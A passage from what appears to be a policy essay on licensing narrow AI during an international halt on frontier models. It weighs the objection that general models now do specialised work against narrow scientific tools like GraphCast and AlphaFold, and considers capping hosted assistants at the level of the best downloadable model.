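The other objection is that the exemption would protect the less valuable part of AI, because general models now do much specialised work. In a Moonshot test described by Maier, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking from an open anatomical model and corrected 36 errors in its calculations of how shoulder muscles act. A narrow tool for that job may never have existed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming tests has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continues, vendors will have less reason to build separate narrow products, and the licence will cover a shrinking share of what people want.

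The objection is strong for schools and offices but weaker for medicine and science. GraphCast learned from weather records and AlphaFold from protein databases, and a language model can help someone use them but does not replace them. Paragraph 3 also lets a supplier use a general model behind a hosted service for a single task, so some of the benefit of general models remains available.

A coalition could go further and allow hosted general assistants that are no more capable than the best model anyone can download. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule treated closed models in much the same way. This limit would be more stable during a halt than it was then, because members would stop publishing stronger models, although a country outside the agreement could still raise it. But the limit is already high. A company could offer schools a hosted model that solves 81 percent of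 Moonshot's hacking tasks, and some members would probably refuse to allow that even though the same model is free to download.
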